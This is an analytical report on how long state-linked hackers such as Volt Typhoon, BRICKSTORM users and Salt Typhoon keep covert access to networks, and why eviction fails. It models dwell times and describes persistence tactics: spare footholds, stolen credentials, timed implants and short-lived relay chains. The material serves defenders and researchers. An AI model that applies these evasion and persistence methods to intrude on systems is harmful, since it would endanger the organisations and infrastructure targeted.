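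Xu and Nguyen's yearly figures from California breach notices do not show the steep fall found in Mandiant's data. The mean time to identify a breach was 69 days in 2012 and 93 days in 2020, with no clear trend in between, while Mandiant's median fell from 243 days to 24. Xu and Nguyen also cite IBM's estimates of the mean, which were 206, 207 and 212 days for 2019 to 2021. These figures are not directly comparable, because means depend heavily on a few very long cases and the California notices include accidental exposures as well as break-ins. The state's law also covers only personal information, so a spy's theft of engineering designs alone would not have to be reported. Even so, the comparison is a reason to doubt that every kind of breach is now found much faster.

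Survival analysis would suit this question, but Xu and Nguyen used other statistical methods and knew of no earlier formal model of these times. The nearest attempt is *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018), which allows for censored data but models the time between successive breaches at the same company. It also had too little data to fit hazard models for each type of breach.

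### What the figures can still support

The errors do not all point the same way, and they matter much more for long intrusions than for the overall median.

| Source of error | Direction | Effect on the overall median | Effect on figures for long intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody finds the intrusion | Down, if careful intruders last longer | Unknown | Possibly very large |
| New intrusions become more common | Down | Very small | Large if growth is fast |
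| Logs begin too late | Down | Small if the evidence goes back two weeks | Large; many durations are only minimums |
| Victims handle small cases themselves | Up | Possibly several days | Small |
| Investigators sweep for one campaign | Up | Small if sweeps supply few cases | Large; long cases are overrepresented |

The number of undiscovered intrusions causes the most uncertainty. Half of the espionage intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 had dwell times of more than 122 days. If there was one undiscovered intrusion for every ten discovered, between 45% and 55% of all espionage intrusions lasted longer than 122 days. If there were as many undiscovered intrusions as discovered ones, the share could be from 25% to 75%. Nobody knows which ratio is closer, so the 122-day median is not enough to tell how long espionage intrusions typically last.

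The figures for criminal attacks are more reliable. Most of these attacks are short, so growth and missing logs barely affect the figures, and a ransom note reveals intruders the defenders would have missed.

Individual long cases are also good evidence of how long covert access can last, though not of how often it lasts that long. If investigators have dated the start of an intrusion correctly, missing logs and undiscovered intrusions cannot make it look longer than it was, so the number of such cases is a minimum.

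## How long have known state intrusions lasted?

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies attribute to the Chinese government, had access to the networks of some American infrastructure operators for at least five years. The other intrusions in the table lasted from about ten months to three years.

| Case | Target | Duration | How investigators dated the start | Who found it | What ended it |
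|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon, longest cases | US infrastructure operators | At least 5 years | Traces that agencies found during incident response | US agencies | Not disclosed |
| Volt Typhoon, Littleton | A small Massachusetts utility | About 9 months to detection, 10 in all | Activity traced back to February 2023 | FBI | The utility rebuilt its network |
| BRICKSTORM, Mandiant's cases | US law, software and technology firms | 393 days on average | Whatever traces survived, since logs had often expired | Mandiant, and some victims who searched old backups | Varied |
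| BRICKSTORM, VerdantBamboo | An unnamed organisation and its IT provider | At least 18 months | Traces on the provider's firewall | Volexity, a security company | A first clean-up failed and a second investigation followed |
| Salt Typhoon | One telecoms company | 3 years | Unclear | Unclear for this company; Microsoft alerted the US government to the wider campaign | Unclear |

These publicly known cases are extremes, and most intrusions by similar groups seem to be far shorter. The security company UltraViolet Cyber cites an April 2026 analysis of China-linked intrusions that found a median dwell time of around 10 days, with some intrusions lasting more than 600. According to that analysis, the intruders chose where to stay long-term based on how valuable the target was.

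The durations are not all comparable, because a long one may describe unbroken access or a series of break-ins with gaps between them. Published accounts often do not make clear which.

### Volt Typhoon's five years

The five-year figure comes from *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, an advisory that CISA issued in February 2024 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The US agencies had investigated break-ins at several organisations, mostly in communications, energy, transport and water. In some of their networks, the agencies saw "indications" that the group had kept access and footholds for at least five years, which would mean it got in by early 2019.

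Other accounts of the campaign give later start dates. *Major Cyber Incident*, a case study by Bamber and Shelley (2026) for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, dates the group's access to infrastructure in Guam and the US mainland from mid-2021.

The agencies did not identify the five-year victims, so it is impossible to tell whether any of them were well defended. The agencies said some of the group's victims were smaller organisations with limited security, so the longest stays may have been in the networks that were easiest to hide in.

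Volt Typhoon mostly kept its access by using valid passwords. It usually broke in through a device such as a firewall or VPN gateway, and rarely used malware afterwards. It returned to the same organisations, often over several years, to check that its access still worked and to steal new credentials. At one victim it probably copied the password database from three domain controllers, the servers that hold a network's accounts, within four years. At another it took the database twice in nine months. An industry partner of the agencies saw the group steal passwords from a third victim at regular intervals.

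The presence in the network therefore lasted for years, but the individual footholds may have been much shorter-lived. A new copy of the database gives the intruder current passwords in place of any that staff have changed since the last theft. But the evidence does not establish that the group could have logged in on any given day. If the three thefts in the four-year case were evenly spaced, with one at the start and one at the end, two years would have passed between visits, and an outsider could not know whether the old passwords still worked after eighteen months.

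The group did very little between thefts. Security companies reported that it went quiet after stealing passwords and did not copy out data, and the agencies saw the same. It deleted selected logs, and in some cases it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours so as not to set off alerts.

This behaviour and the choice of targets led the US agencies to judge with high confidence that the group was pre-positioning rather than spying in the usual sense. Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping access now so as to be able to disrupt a system in a later crisis. The disruption would come through operational technology (OT), the equipment that controls physical processes such as pumps and power lines. In one confirmed case the intruders had already reached a control system and were in a position to move to a second. Microsoft had reached a narrower conclusion in May 2023, with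 medium confidence. According to Bamber and Shelley, it thought the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia. China denies any involvement.

### Ten months in Littleton

The best-documented Volt Typhoon intrusion took place at the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a public utility that serves two towns northwest of Boston. The utility generates no electricity and is not part of the bulk electric system.

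On Friday 17 November 2023, Nick Lawler of the Littleton utility got a call from a man who claimed to be from the FBI. According to the American Public Power Association, the caller told him that the utility was one of about 200 infrastructure organisations that Volt Typhoon had broken into, and asked him to click on a link sent to his personal email address. Lawler thought it was a scam. He took the caller's name and rang the local FBI office, but was not convinced until federal agents arrived on Monday morning.

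The utility had been installing sensors on its OT for a month or two, but it first learned of the intrusion from the FBI. The sensors then helped show where the intruders had been, and Dragos, the industrial security company that supplied the monitoring, found that they had moved between machines close to the operational systems. Dragos traced the intrusion back to February 2023, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months*. The intruders had taken information about operating procedures and the layout of the grid, unlike in cases where the group took only passwords.

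The defences were weak. A contractor had not installed a firewall update, passwords for key systems did not change regularly, and anyone with an administrator's login could reach the whole network.

Federal officials delayed removing the intruders so they could watch them and learn their methods, which left the utility exposed for about another month. OPM had made the same choice in 2014, when a second intruder got in while the agency was watching the first. Littleton has reported no such harm. With CISA's help, it rebuilt its network from scratch and separated the important parts from one another.

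ITPro's *300 days under the radar* slightly overstates the dwell time, which was between 262 and 289 days, from some day in February to 17 November. Including the month when federal officials were watching the intruders, their total access lasted roughly 290 to 320 days, so 300 is a better estimate of that total.

A few five-year cases are compatible with a typical stay of under a year. If an intrusion had the same chance of ending each day and the median stay were 122 days, as for espionage cases in Mandiant's 2025 data, only about one intrusion in 32,000 would last five years, so even one such case among 200 victims would be very unlikely. With a median of 275 days, about as long as the group went undetected in Littleton, 1% of intrusions would last five years, or two in 200. The real median would have to be longer if many of the 200 intrusions began less than five years before the count,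 or if "some" victims meant more than two.

### The routers that hid the group

Volt Typhoon hid its origin by routing its traffic through hijacked home and small-office routers, so its connections seemed to victims to come from ordinary addresses and not from China. The Justice Department announced that in December 2023, in a court-authorised operation, US officials removed the KV Botnet malware from hundreds of routers in the United States and took steps to prevent reinfection.

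The malware on these routers could not survive a power cut, Defense One (2024) reported, so the operators had to hijack a router again each time its owner switched it off and on. They also noticed when they were losing the network. Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the US telecoms company Lumen Technologies, recorded a burst of attempts to hijack routers between 8 and 11 December, according to SC Media. The team thought the operators had probably been monitoring their routers before the FBI stepped in. Publicity also disrupted the network. One part of it, used mainly to scan for targets, went quiet for about fifteen days after the team first described the network, according to Lumen's *KV-botnet*.

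Losing the routers took away one way for the group to hide where its connections came from, but did not evict it from any victim's network. Anyone who still had a working password could use it from somewhere else.

Volt Typhoon had a second relay system in 2024, when the group seemed to need months to recover from the December 2023 operation. SecurityScorecard researchers found that it had quickly set up new servers but saw no traffic through them until September, according to Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024). In October 2026, Black Lotus Labs revealed the second system, which its researchers call Silent Train. The group had begun building it before the December 2023 operation and used it more heavily afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026).

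Silent Train was designed to leave little evidence. The group linked a few hijacked devices into a chain, used it for about four hours on average, and then took it apart. Lead researcher Michael Horka said the group could assemble a new chain from different devices in less than two minutes (Kapko, 2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*). Each session usually targeted one to five victims. Early on, the operators restored the devices to their original state after a single use.

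This case has the widest gap between how long a foothold lasted and how long the intruder stayed. The group may have held a relay device for only a few hours while its access to a victim's network lasted for months or years. A police operation against the relays would also achieve little because, as Horka put it, "there isn't one network to take down".

Black Lotus Labs has warned hundreds of victims in about three years, including telecoms companies, government bodies, defence contractors, universities, and water and energy organisations. Hawaii, California and Texas, which all host major military bases, were the most frequent targets. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Energy Department facilities were also affected. A warning shows that the group reached a victim, but not how long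 it stayed. Horka cautioned that the findings did not cover all of the group's activity, and in several cases the intruders had erased or altered logs.

### Volt Typhoon in 2026

American officials and researchers disagree about whether Volt Typhoon achieved what it wanted. At a conference in July 2025, Kristina Walter, director of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, said the group had wanted to persist quietly in networks for a very long time so that it could disrupt them if it needed to, and that it had "really failed" (TechRadar, *NSA says Volt Typhoon was ‘not successful’ at persisting in critical infrastructure*).

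Rob Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, disagreed early in 2026. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* quotes him as saying that the group was still "very active" and that some compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries were ones "we will never find". He thought several of the largest electricity companies could detect and remove the intruders, but many water utilities would never be able to.

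Both have an interest in their conclusions. The NSA was describing the results of a campaign it had helped run, and Dragos sells monitoring to utilities. Walter is right that the group lost its secrecy, since agencies and companies have exposed its methods and notified hundreds of victims. But those notifications don't show what is happening in networks that nobody has searched. Walter's verdict also looks premature because the group was using Silent Train against new victims when she spoke. Lee's claim about sites that will never be found is harder to test, almost by definition. When reporters pressed US officials for the number of victims, the officials said any figure was "likely an underestimate".

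Volt Typhoon may also get some of its access from another group, SYLVANITE, which Dragos describes as breaking into utilities and then handing over the access. A handover makes an intrusion harder to date, because an investigator who looks only for Volt Typhoon's usual methods may miss the earlier break-in and start the count too late.

Volt Typhoon's methods also seem to be changing. In 2024 the agencies found that it mostly used stolen passwords and rarely left malware behind. Help Net Security reports that it has since attacked central management systems, from which an intruder can reach many machines without breaking into each one. Investigators working with Black Lotus Labs found hidden programs on those systems that ran only in memory. Cisco's researchers described a group that installed custom malware to keep its access to network controllers, and whose infrastructure overlaps considerably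 with Silent Train. If that group is Volt Typhoon, it no longer depends on passwords alone.

### BRICKSTORM's 393 days

The BRICKSTORM cases are the best evidence that spies can stay in commercial networks for more than a year. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes the intrusions that Mandiant had investigated since March 2025 and that produced the 393-day average. Most of the victims were law firms, technology companies, online software providers and business process outsourcing companies. Mandiant attributes the campaign to UNC5221, its label for a group with suspected links to China, and to closely related groups.

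Breaking into a software provider can give an intruder a way into its customers' networks, and information stolen from technology companies can help intruders find new software flaws. The intruders often wanted the email of particular people, such as system administrators, developers, and people whose work related to China's economic or intelligence interests.

Investigators could rarely establish how the intruders got in, because the early logs had often expired and the intruders used scripts to hide their entry. In at least one case, the intruders exploited a flaw that the manufacturer did not yet know about. Elsewhere, Mandiant found signs of early activity on devices at the network's border, but no definite proof of how the intruders compromised them.

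The 393-day average may be too low because of lost records or too high because of searches for the backdoor. Mandiant knows of several customers who found BRICKSTORM by searching their backups. In several cases the backdoor was no longer on the live system, and investigators recognised it only in an old backup image. Without the backups, those footholds would be missing from the statistics.

The intruders typically controlled a victim's network through one copy of BRICKSTORM and kept two or more other compromised appliances in reserve. Mandiant found no malware sample or control address that the intruders had used against more than one victim, so the evidence from one company was of little help in searching another's network.

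Mandiant recovered a copy of the BRICKSTORM implant with a timer that kept it silent until a set date several months ahead. The intruders had placed it on an internal server after the victim began its incident response. An investigator watching for suspicious outgoing connections would have seen nothing from it until that date, perhaps long after the company had declared the incident over. Mandiant concluded that the intruders were monitoring the response and adapting to it.

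CrowdStrike's *Unveiling WARP PANDA* describes a similar pattern. WARP PANDA is CrowdStrike's name for a group that also uses BRICKSTORM. In one case, the group downloaded a victim's files about its network engineering and incident-response teams. In another, it registered its own device for a user's two-step login, which let it pass the second step.

In the case Mandiant described, investigators found the implant despite its timer. Dwell time would not have included the implant even if it had stayed hidden, because dwell time ends at detection and the intruders planted the implant after the victim had detected them.

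### What BRICKSTORM investigations added in 2026

The 393-day average does not describe every group that uses BRICKSTORM. Mandiant's figure covers UNC5221 and closely related groups, while MITRE's *BRICKSTORM* (2026) lists five China-linked users, including UNC5221, WARP PANDA, UNC6201 and SYLVANITE. Dragos accuses SYLVANITE of giving Volt Typhoon access to utility networks, so a group linked to Volt Typhoon has used the same backdoor as the spies who broke into law firms. This does not prove that Volt Typhoon received access through BRICKSTORM, but it does make it harder to tell espionage from preparation for sabotage by the malware alone.

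A recent case involves a group that the security company Volexity calls VerdantBamboo. According to The Hacker News (2026), Volexity believes the group overlaps with UNC5221 and WARP PANDA. Volexity found it in September 2025 while responding to an incident at an unnamed organisation. The intruders had installed BRICKSTORM on a file-storage appliance and occasionally connected to it through the victim's VPN. Because the VPN had assigned them addresses, their connections to the appliance would have looked like those of staff working from home.

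Cybersensus' *A Breach That Kept Restarting* reports that the intruders returned within days of the organisation's cleanup. They used stolen credentials to set up their own VPN access on the victim's firewall, then put new malware on another storage device. The second break-in led Volexity to examine the company that managed the victim's IT systems. Volexity found a version of BRICKSTORM on a firewall there, with evidence that intruders had compromised the device at least 18 months earlier.

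The 18 months therefore seem to come from the provider's firewall. SecuriTricks' *VerdantBamboo* (2026), which reproduces a summary of Volexity's findings, applies the period to the victim and its provider together. Of these cases, the firewall is the closest to a single long-lived foothold. The evidence places an intruder on the device at the start and end of the period, but doesn't prove that the backdoor worked every day in between.

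The failed clean-up resembles the one at OPM in 2014, where responders removed one intruder and missed another. In VerdantBamboo's case, the clean-up removed the malware but left stolen credentials that still worked. The provider was also compromised, and the victim could have cleaned every machine it owned without touching the provider's firewall.

An 18-month intrusion is not exceptional for BRICKSTORM. If ongoing intrusions had the same chance of ending each day, the 393-day average would mean that about a quarter lasted at least 18 months and half ended within 272 days. Vega's *BRICKSTORM* (2026), a brief from another security company, also mentions confirmed dwell times of more than 17 months. These figures are consistent, but they may partly describe the same investigations, so they are not independent confirmation.

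### Salt Typhoon and other long campaigns

Salt Typhoon, which US officials link to China's Ministry of State Security, is known for breaking into telecoms companies. According to Just Security's *What It Takes to Stop the Next Salt Typhoon* (2025), media reports in September 2024 confirmed that the group had infiltrated nine major providers and obtained data on thousands of users, including Donald Trump and JD Vance.

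UltraViolet Cyber reports that Salt Typhoon stayed inside at least one large telecoms company undetected for three years. This is the least well supported of the long durations in the table, since the public source is a security vendor's summary that does not name the company. AFCEA, an American association for military communications and intelligence, dates the group's activity back to at least 2019, but that does not mean any one company had an intruder for that long.

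Timothy Haugh, then the NSA's director, acknowledged that his agency had not seen the activity in American telecoms networks until Microsoft raised the alarm, The Cipher Brief reported. It is also unclear whether the intruders have gone. Analysts writing in Just Security in July 2025 saw no sign that the companies had fully dealt with the intrusion, and in September 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, was still warning about the group. Although the detection has a known date, no date for the intruders' removal has been made public two years after the intrusion was exposed.

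The age of a hacking campaign can easily be mistaken for the length of an intrusion. In a newer case, US officials in August 2026 seized internet domains belonging to QTFY, a hacking operation run through a private company in Nanjing. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* reports that QTFY had been active since 2018. The most clearly dated break-ins, at three Energy Department national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health, began in September 2024, and the officials' account gives no length of stay for any of them.

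The eight years are how long QTFY survived as an organisation, even though the FBI had been investigating it since at least 2019. It tried and failed to get into the US Senate's network in March 2026 and an American election system in June.

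## What ends covert access, and what lets it survive?

Covert access can end in five ways: routine maintenance removes a foothold, the victim detects the intrusion, an outsider warns the victim, investigators expose the same campaign at another victim, or the intruder makes a mistake. On a well-monitored computer, detection by the victim is probably the biggest threat to the intruder. On a device that nobody monitors, access may last until someone replaces the device or a warning arrives, which can take years. Detection alone does not end access, because the victim still has to find every foothold.

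### Five hazards that add up

If the five causes act independently, the total hazard is the sum of their rates. The daily rates below are invented for illustration. They describe an intruder with a single foothold, either on a server running EDR or on an appliance, such as a firewall, that cannot run it.

| Cause | Monitored server | Unmonitored appliance |
|---|---|---|
| Routine change (patches, new hardware, new passwords) | 0.20% | 0.05% |
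| The victim's own detection | 0.60% | 0.02% |
| Warning from outside | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Exposure of the campaign at another victim | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| The intruder's own mistakes | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| **Total hazard per day** | **1.00%** | **0.25%** |
| Median duration of access | 69 days | 277 days |
| Still has access after one year | 2.6% | 40% |
| Still has access after five years | Almost none | 1% |

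When the rates are constant, each cause's share of endings is its rate divided by the total rate. On the server, the victim's own detection ends 60% of intrusions. On the appliance it ends only 8%, while outside warnings end 40% and exposure at another victim ends 24%, so nearly two-thirds of endings depend on someone else's discovery. The appliance's total rate implies an average of 400 days of access, close to the 393-day average for BRICKSTORM intrusions.

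Median survival time depends most on the largest rate. Halving the server's detection rate would raise the median from 69 days to 99, while halving its rate of routine change would raise it only to 77. On the appliance, raising the victim's detection rate to 0.30%, half the server's rate, would cut the median from 277 days to 131.

Published evidence gives only a rough idea of how often covert access ends or survives. Patching closes the way in but doesn't remove intruders who have already entered. Kutscher reports that in 2018 attackers began exploiting a flaw 63 days after its patch on average, but by 2025 they began an estimated seven days before it. Replacing a device or changing a password is more likely than patching to end access.

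In Mandiant's 2025 cases, victims discovered about 60% of intrusions themselves and learned of about 40% from outsiders, excluding cases in which the attackers announced themselves, which a spy would not do. The median dwell time was 26 days when outsiders warned the victim and 9 days when victims found the intrusion themselves. These figures cover both criminals and spies, and outsiders may account for a larger share of discoveries in espionage cases.

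Intruders' mistakes are the hardest cause to measure, because investigators seldom know which one gave an intruder away. Even careful groups make them. The Volt Typhoon advisory from CISA and its partners cites industry reports that some of the group's commands looked experimental, with operators adjusting and repeating them. Each failed attempt can leave another record in a log.

The model has two weaknesses. The causes overlap, since an outside warning often follows an investigation at another victim. The rates also change over time. The risk from exposure elsewhere may be close to zero for years and then jump on the day a security company publishes its findings.

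### Why long intrusions cluster where monitoring is weak

The chance of discovery falls sharply as an intrusion gets older. Kutscher gives the share of Mandiant's 2025 cases discovered in each period after the intrusion began, and these shares can be used to estimate the daily chance of discovery for intruders still hidden.

| Time since the intrusion began | Still hidden at the start | Found in this period | Approximate hazard per day |
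|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 100% | 41.5% | 7.7% |
| 8 to 30 days | 58% | 20.1% | 1.8% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 38% | 26.7% | 0.8% |
| 6 months to 1 year | 12% | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| 1 to 5 years | 6% | 5.8% | 0.2% |

An intruder who had stayed hidden for a year was therefore about 30 times less likely to be found on a given day than one who had just arrived. Much of this difference arises because defenders find the careless intruders first, which leaves the more careful ones. The table also includes only intrusions that somebody eventually found, so the real hazard in the last row is probably lower.

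Deleted records may also help covert access survive. According to Kutscher, organisations often keep EDR alerts for 180 days or more but typically keep the detailed activity data behind them for only 7 to 30 days. If nobody notices the intruder's first steps within that time, an analyst who becomes suspicious later has much less to examine.

Mandiant describes four espionage campaigns in which intruders stayed in some networks for several years. Two, BRICKSTORM and Salt Typhoon, relied on network devices and other equipment that cannot run EDR. In the third, suspected Iranian spies often reached aerospace and defence companies through less well-defended suppliers. In the fourth, the intruders kept their programs in the memory of machines that rarely restarted, and weak logging and limited EDR helped them stay hidden. Restarting the machines would have removed the programs, so the intruders'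 access depended partly on the victims neglecting routine maintenance.

Intruders can also hide in the hypervisor, the software that runs many virtual computers on one physical machine. EDR may miss them there even if it covers every virtual computer. In one of Mandiant's cases, an intruder ran an extra virtual computer that did not appear in the hypervisor's own list.

Defenders also lose track of what they own. Yoder and colleagues advise companies to look for appliances they meant to retire but never did, and for equipment left over from sales trials. An appliance missing from the inventory probably gets no patches and sends no logs to the security team. Nobody is likely to replace it on schedule either, so both detection and routine change are less likely to end an intruder's access.

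These cases don't prove that weak monitoring alone makes intrusions last longer, because the groups that use such hiding places are also among the most skilled and might keep their access longer than average anywhere.

### Why a stolen account leaves fewer traces

Defenders can look for malware as a file or a running program. It usually connects to the intruder, and a copy may survive in a backup. Use of a stolen password may leave only login records, which disappear when the log expires. In the cases Mandiant classifies as stolen credentials, the first evidence of an intruder is typically a login with a valid password.

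Even malware is hard to distinguish from legitimate software, because many legitimate programs also arrange to restart after a reboot, and a simple detection rule raises an alert for all of them. *Accurate and Scalable Detection and Investigation of Cyber Persistence Threats* (Liu, Shoaib and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that analysts spend about 30 minutes on each alert, that up to 99% of alerts are false, and that security teams ignore more than two-thirds of them.

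Liu and colleagues built a detector that looks for two linked events instead of one. The first is any change that could let an intruder return, such as a new account or a program set to start automatically. The second is a later remote connection that the detector can trace back to that change. It also checks for other signs of an attack nearby. In tests on public data sets and simulated attacks modelled on real attack groups, it produced 93% fewer false alarms on average than existing methods.

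The detector covers about a third of the 99 persistence techniques in MITRE's catalogue and leaves out cloud systems. It also needs detailed logs from an operating system that the intruder has not tampered with, and edge devices seldom provide such logs. An intruder who uses an existing employee's password might never make the first change the detector looks for.

A password change can end an intruder's access through a stolen account, even if nobody has detected the intruder. This is why Volt Typhoon kept returning to steal new credentials.

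### When spare footholds help

An intruder can reduce the risk of losing access by keeping several footholds. Liu and colleagues note that persistence techniques, which are methods of keeping access, do not always work, so groups such as the Russian espionage group APT29 use several at once. MITRE's data link APT29 to 25 persistence techniques.

If each of n footholds survives a year with probability p, and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one survives is

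1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If responders have a 50% chance of finding each foothold, an attacker with five footholds has a 97% chance of keeping at least one, but only if finding one does not lead responders to the others.

Suppose that in one year each foothold has a 20% chance of being discovered, a 30% chance of disappearing through routine change, and a 50% chance of surviving. If discovering one foothold leads responders to all of them, an intruder with n footholds keeps access only if none is discovered and at least one survives, which has probability 0.8ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ.

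| Footholds | Access survives if fates are independent | Access survives if one discovery exposes all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 55% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 49% |
| 5 | 97% | 33% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 11% |

In the last column, a second foothold helps the intruder a little, and each additional one leaves the intruder worse off. Real responses fall somewhere between the two columns, depending on how thoroughly the victim searches.

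A campaign can also lose access to many victims at once. If there is a 30% chance that someone publishes a reliable way to recognise the campaign, and every victim uses it, no number of spare footholds can raise the chance of survival above 70%.

Intruders try to avoid detection by making their tools different for each victim. Gardiner, Cova and Nagaraja (2014) noted in *Command & Control* that malware made for one target rarely turns up elsewhere, so researchers are less likely to write signatures for it. Yoder and colleagues warn that lists of BRICKSTORM control addresses and malware samples soon go out of date for the same reason.

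The samples still shared features, however, and Yoder and colleagues found that scanning files for them was the most effective way to detect BRICKSTORM on appliances. They published rules and a scanning program for others to use, so finding the malware at some victims could help expose it at others. But some victims will never run the scan, and others do not know that they have the appliance.

### The cost of staying in touch

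An intruder who never contacts a foothold cannot know whether it still works. At the appliance's 0.05% daily rate of loss to routine changes, about 17% of unattended footholds would be gone after a year and 60% after five. Contact lets the intruder repair what has failed and steal new passwords, but it also creates traffic and log entries that defenders can notice.

Suppose each contact has a 1% chance of exposing the intruder. After 69 contacts, the chance of exposure is about 50%. An intruder who connects every day reaches that point in 69 days, and one who connects once a month takes nearly six years. If better monitoring raises the chance per contact to 5%, the intruder reaches that point after about 14 contacts, or 14 months at one a month.

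Defenders can therefore shorten intrusions by making each contact easier to detect. Gardiner and colleagues recommended learning a network's normal traffic and looking for anomalies, such as connections at regular intervals. This works especially well for appliances because they have few reasons to contact the internet. According to Yoder and colleagues, an appliance's management address should normally connect only to download updates and send crash reports to the manufacturer, so a connection to anyone else justifies a forensic examination.

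Intruders respond by connecting less often or by making their traffic look ordinary. BRICKSTORM sent its traffic through well-known commercial cloud services, and Volt Typhoon often used the victim's own VPN. Long silences also reduce the risk, and Liu and colleagues describe groups that disconnect after establishing persistence and return later. But a silent intruder collects no data and can't see changes in the network, which is a bigger problem for a spy than for someone who only wants to be able to return.

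### Why eviction fails

Responders can remove only the footholds they know about, and the intruder can return through any they miss. If they have an independent 90% chance of finding each foothold, they find all of them 73% of the time when there are three and 59% of the time when there are five.

Missing logs make it more likely that a company will clean every infected machine but leave the original way in open, because it may have no evidence of how the intruder entered. Kutscher notes that even organisations with a full year of logs cannot reconstruct the average BRICKSTORM intrusion from beginning to end.

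Some footholds also survive clean-up. Kutscher writes that backdoors on network appliances "routinely" survive standard remediation and restarts. Mandiant says the same of backdoors in hypervisors. Rebuilding a virtual server doesn't remove an intruder from the hypervisor it runs on.

Responders often have to choose between preserving evidence and keeping the network running. Switching off a device can destroy traces in its memory, but leaving it on may leave the intruder connected. Core network equipment is especially difficult because an organisation may have no spare to use while investigators examine it.

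The intruder may also break in again after an eviction. UNC5221, one of the groups that use BRICKSTORM, exploited two previously unknown flaws in the same VPN product within three months in 2025. Mandiant saw this as an effort to keep access to such gateways despite the manufacturer's fixes.

### How often intruders return

There is no reliable current figure for how often evicted intruders return. Mandiant's "prior compromise" category covered 10% of its 2025 cases and 30% of those involving ransomware, but Kutscher defines it as an intruder entering through a foothold that a *separate* group established. These figures therefore measure how often one group's access passes to another, not how often a victim's clean-up fails.

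The evidence on attackers returning after eviction comes from individual cases, such as OPM and VerdantBamboo. These cannot show how often attackers return, because evictions without further incident rarely become public. Volt Typhoon's repeat visits cannot show this either, because they include returns to victims who had never detected the group.

The rate at which intruders return would also be hard to interpret. An intruder seen again after six months may have broken in anew or may never have left, and you need good logs to tell which. Some returns go unnoticed, so a victim with poor monitoring could appear to have had none.

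### Did the telecoms companies evict Salt Typhoon?

On 3 December 2024, more than two months after the first reports of Salt Typhoon's break-ins at telecom companies, the FBI and CISA had no timeline for removing the group completely, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). One official said the government could not be certain the intruders were out because it still did not know the scope of their activity (Stars and Stripes, 2024). Officials suggested that some networks were clear but others were not.

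The difficulty does not seem to have come from unusually advanced methods. A senior CISA official told reporters that none of the group's methods appeared new or highly sophisticated, and that many of the ways it got in matched known weaknesses in telecoms infrastructure.

Later that month, AT&T and Verizon declared their networks secure. AT&T said, "We detect no activity by nation-state actors in our networks at this time" (Fortune, 2024), but added that it was still monitoring and remediating its networks. Verizon said it had contained the incident and an independent security firm had confirmed this. Neither company said when it had removed the intruders, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

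The value of a statement like AT&T's depends on how good the monitoring is. Suppose the chance that an intruder remains is 50% before anyone looks. Finding nothing lowers that chance to 9% if the monitoring would catch a remaining intruder 90% of the time, but only to 44% if it would catch one 20% of the time. Salt Typhoon used routers and other network devices, where detection is weakest, and had strong reason to stay hidden after its exposure.

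Experts who spoke to CyberScoop similarly objected that the companies' statements described one moment and ignored the many ways the group could get back in. US officials continued to say the group was active in American networks. In a 2025 statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Maria Cantwell said the FBI could not predict when there would be a "full eviction". She also quoted Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, as saying "We are still being exploited."

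Cantwell is a critic of the companies, and continued attacks on the industry do not prove that AT&T or Verizon still had intruders. Mandiant's security assessments of the two companies might settle the question. Both companies commissioned the assessments and acknowledge that they exist, but as of February 2026 neither had given them to Congress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*. Mandiant had not provided them either, apparently on the companies' instructions.

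## How long does access last inside the best-defended networks?

Intruders have stayed for between one month and nearly two years in the networks of security companies, large software makers and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. In most of these cases, they reached something valuable before anyone noticed them.

| Victim | First evidence | Detection | Interval | Who noticed | What the intruders reached |
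|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | About January 2019 | 12 December 2020 | About 23 months | FireEye, a security company | The system that builds its software |
| FireEye | March 2020 at the earliest | November 2020 | 8 months at most | Its own staff | Its tools for testing customers |
| Microsoft's email service | 15 May 2023 | 15 June 2023 | 1 month | The US State Department, a customer | Senior officials' email |
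| Microsoft's corporate network | Late November 2023 | 12 January 2024 | 6 to 7 weeks | Its own staff | Sensitive email and source code |
| MITRE | 31 December 2023 | April 2024 | 3 to 4 months | Its own staff | A research network, but not the main one |
| F5 | Late 2023 | 9 August 2025 | About 20 months | Not disclosed | Source code and details of unfixed flaws |

These organisations employ many security specialists, but the intruders usually attacked where the defences were weaker. Their entry points included a research network, a neglected device and the laptop of an engineer whose company Microsoft had just bought.

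### SolarWinds and the customers who noticed

In the SolarWinds campaign, Russian intruders hid a backdoor in the Orion program so that customers installed it with an ordinary update. SolarWinds at first dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019, but in May 2021 it moved the date back. According to TechTarget, the intruders had been in its systems for nine months before they tested their method on Orion in October 2019. That puts the start around January 2019, though SolarWinds still did not know exactly when or how they had first broken in. A few months of further investigation had raised the estimated length of the intrusion from about 15 months to 23.

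Orion releases carried the SUNBURST backdoor from 20 February 2020. In June the intruders removed their code from SolarWinds' systems, six months before the company learned of it. They gave up this access, presumably because it had served its purpose, rather than losing it to defenders or routine maintenance. The Belfer Center at Harvard reports that SolarWinds had by then sent altered updates to 18,000 customers.

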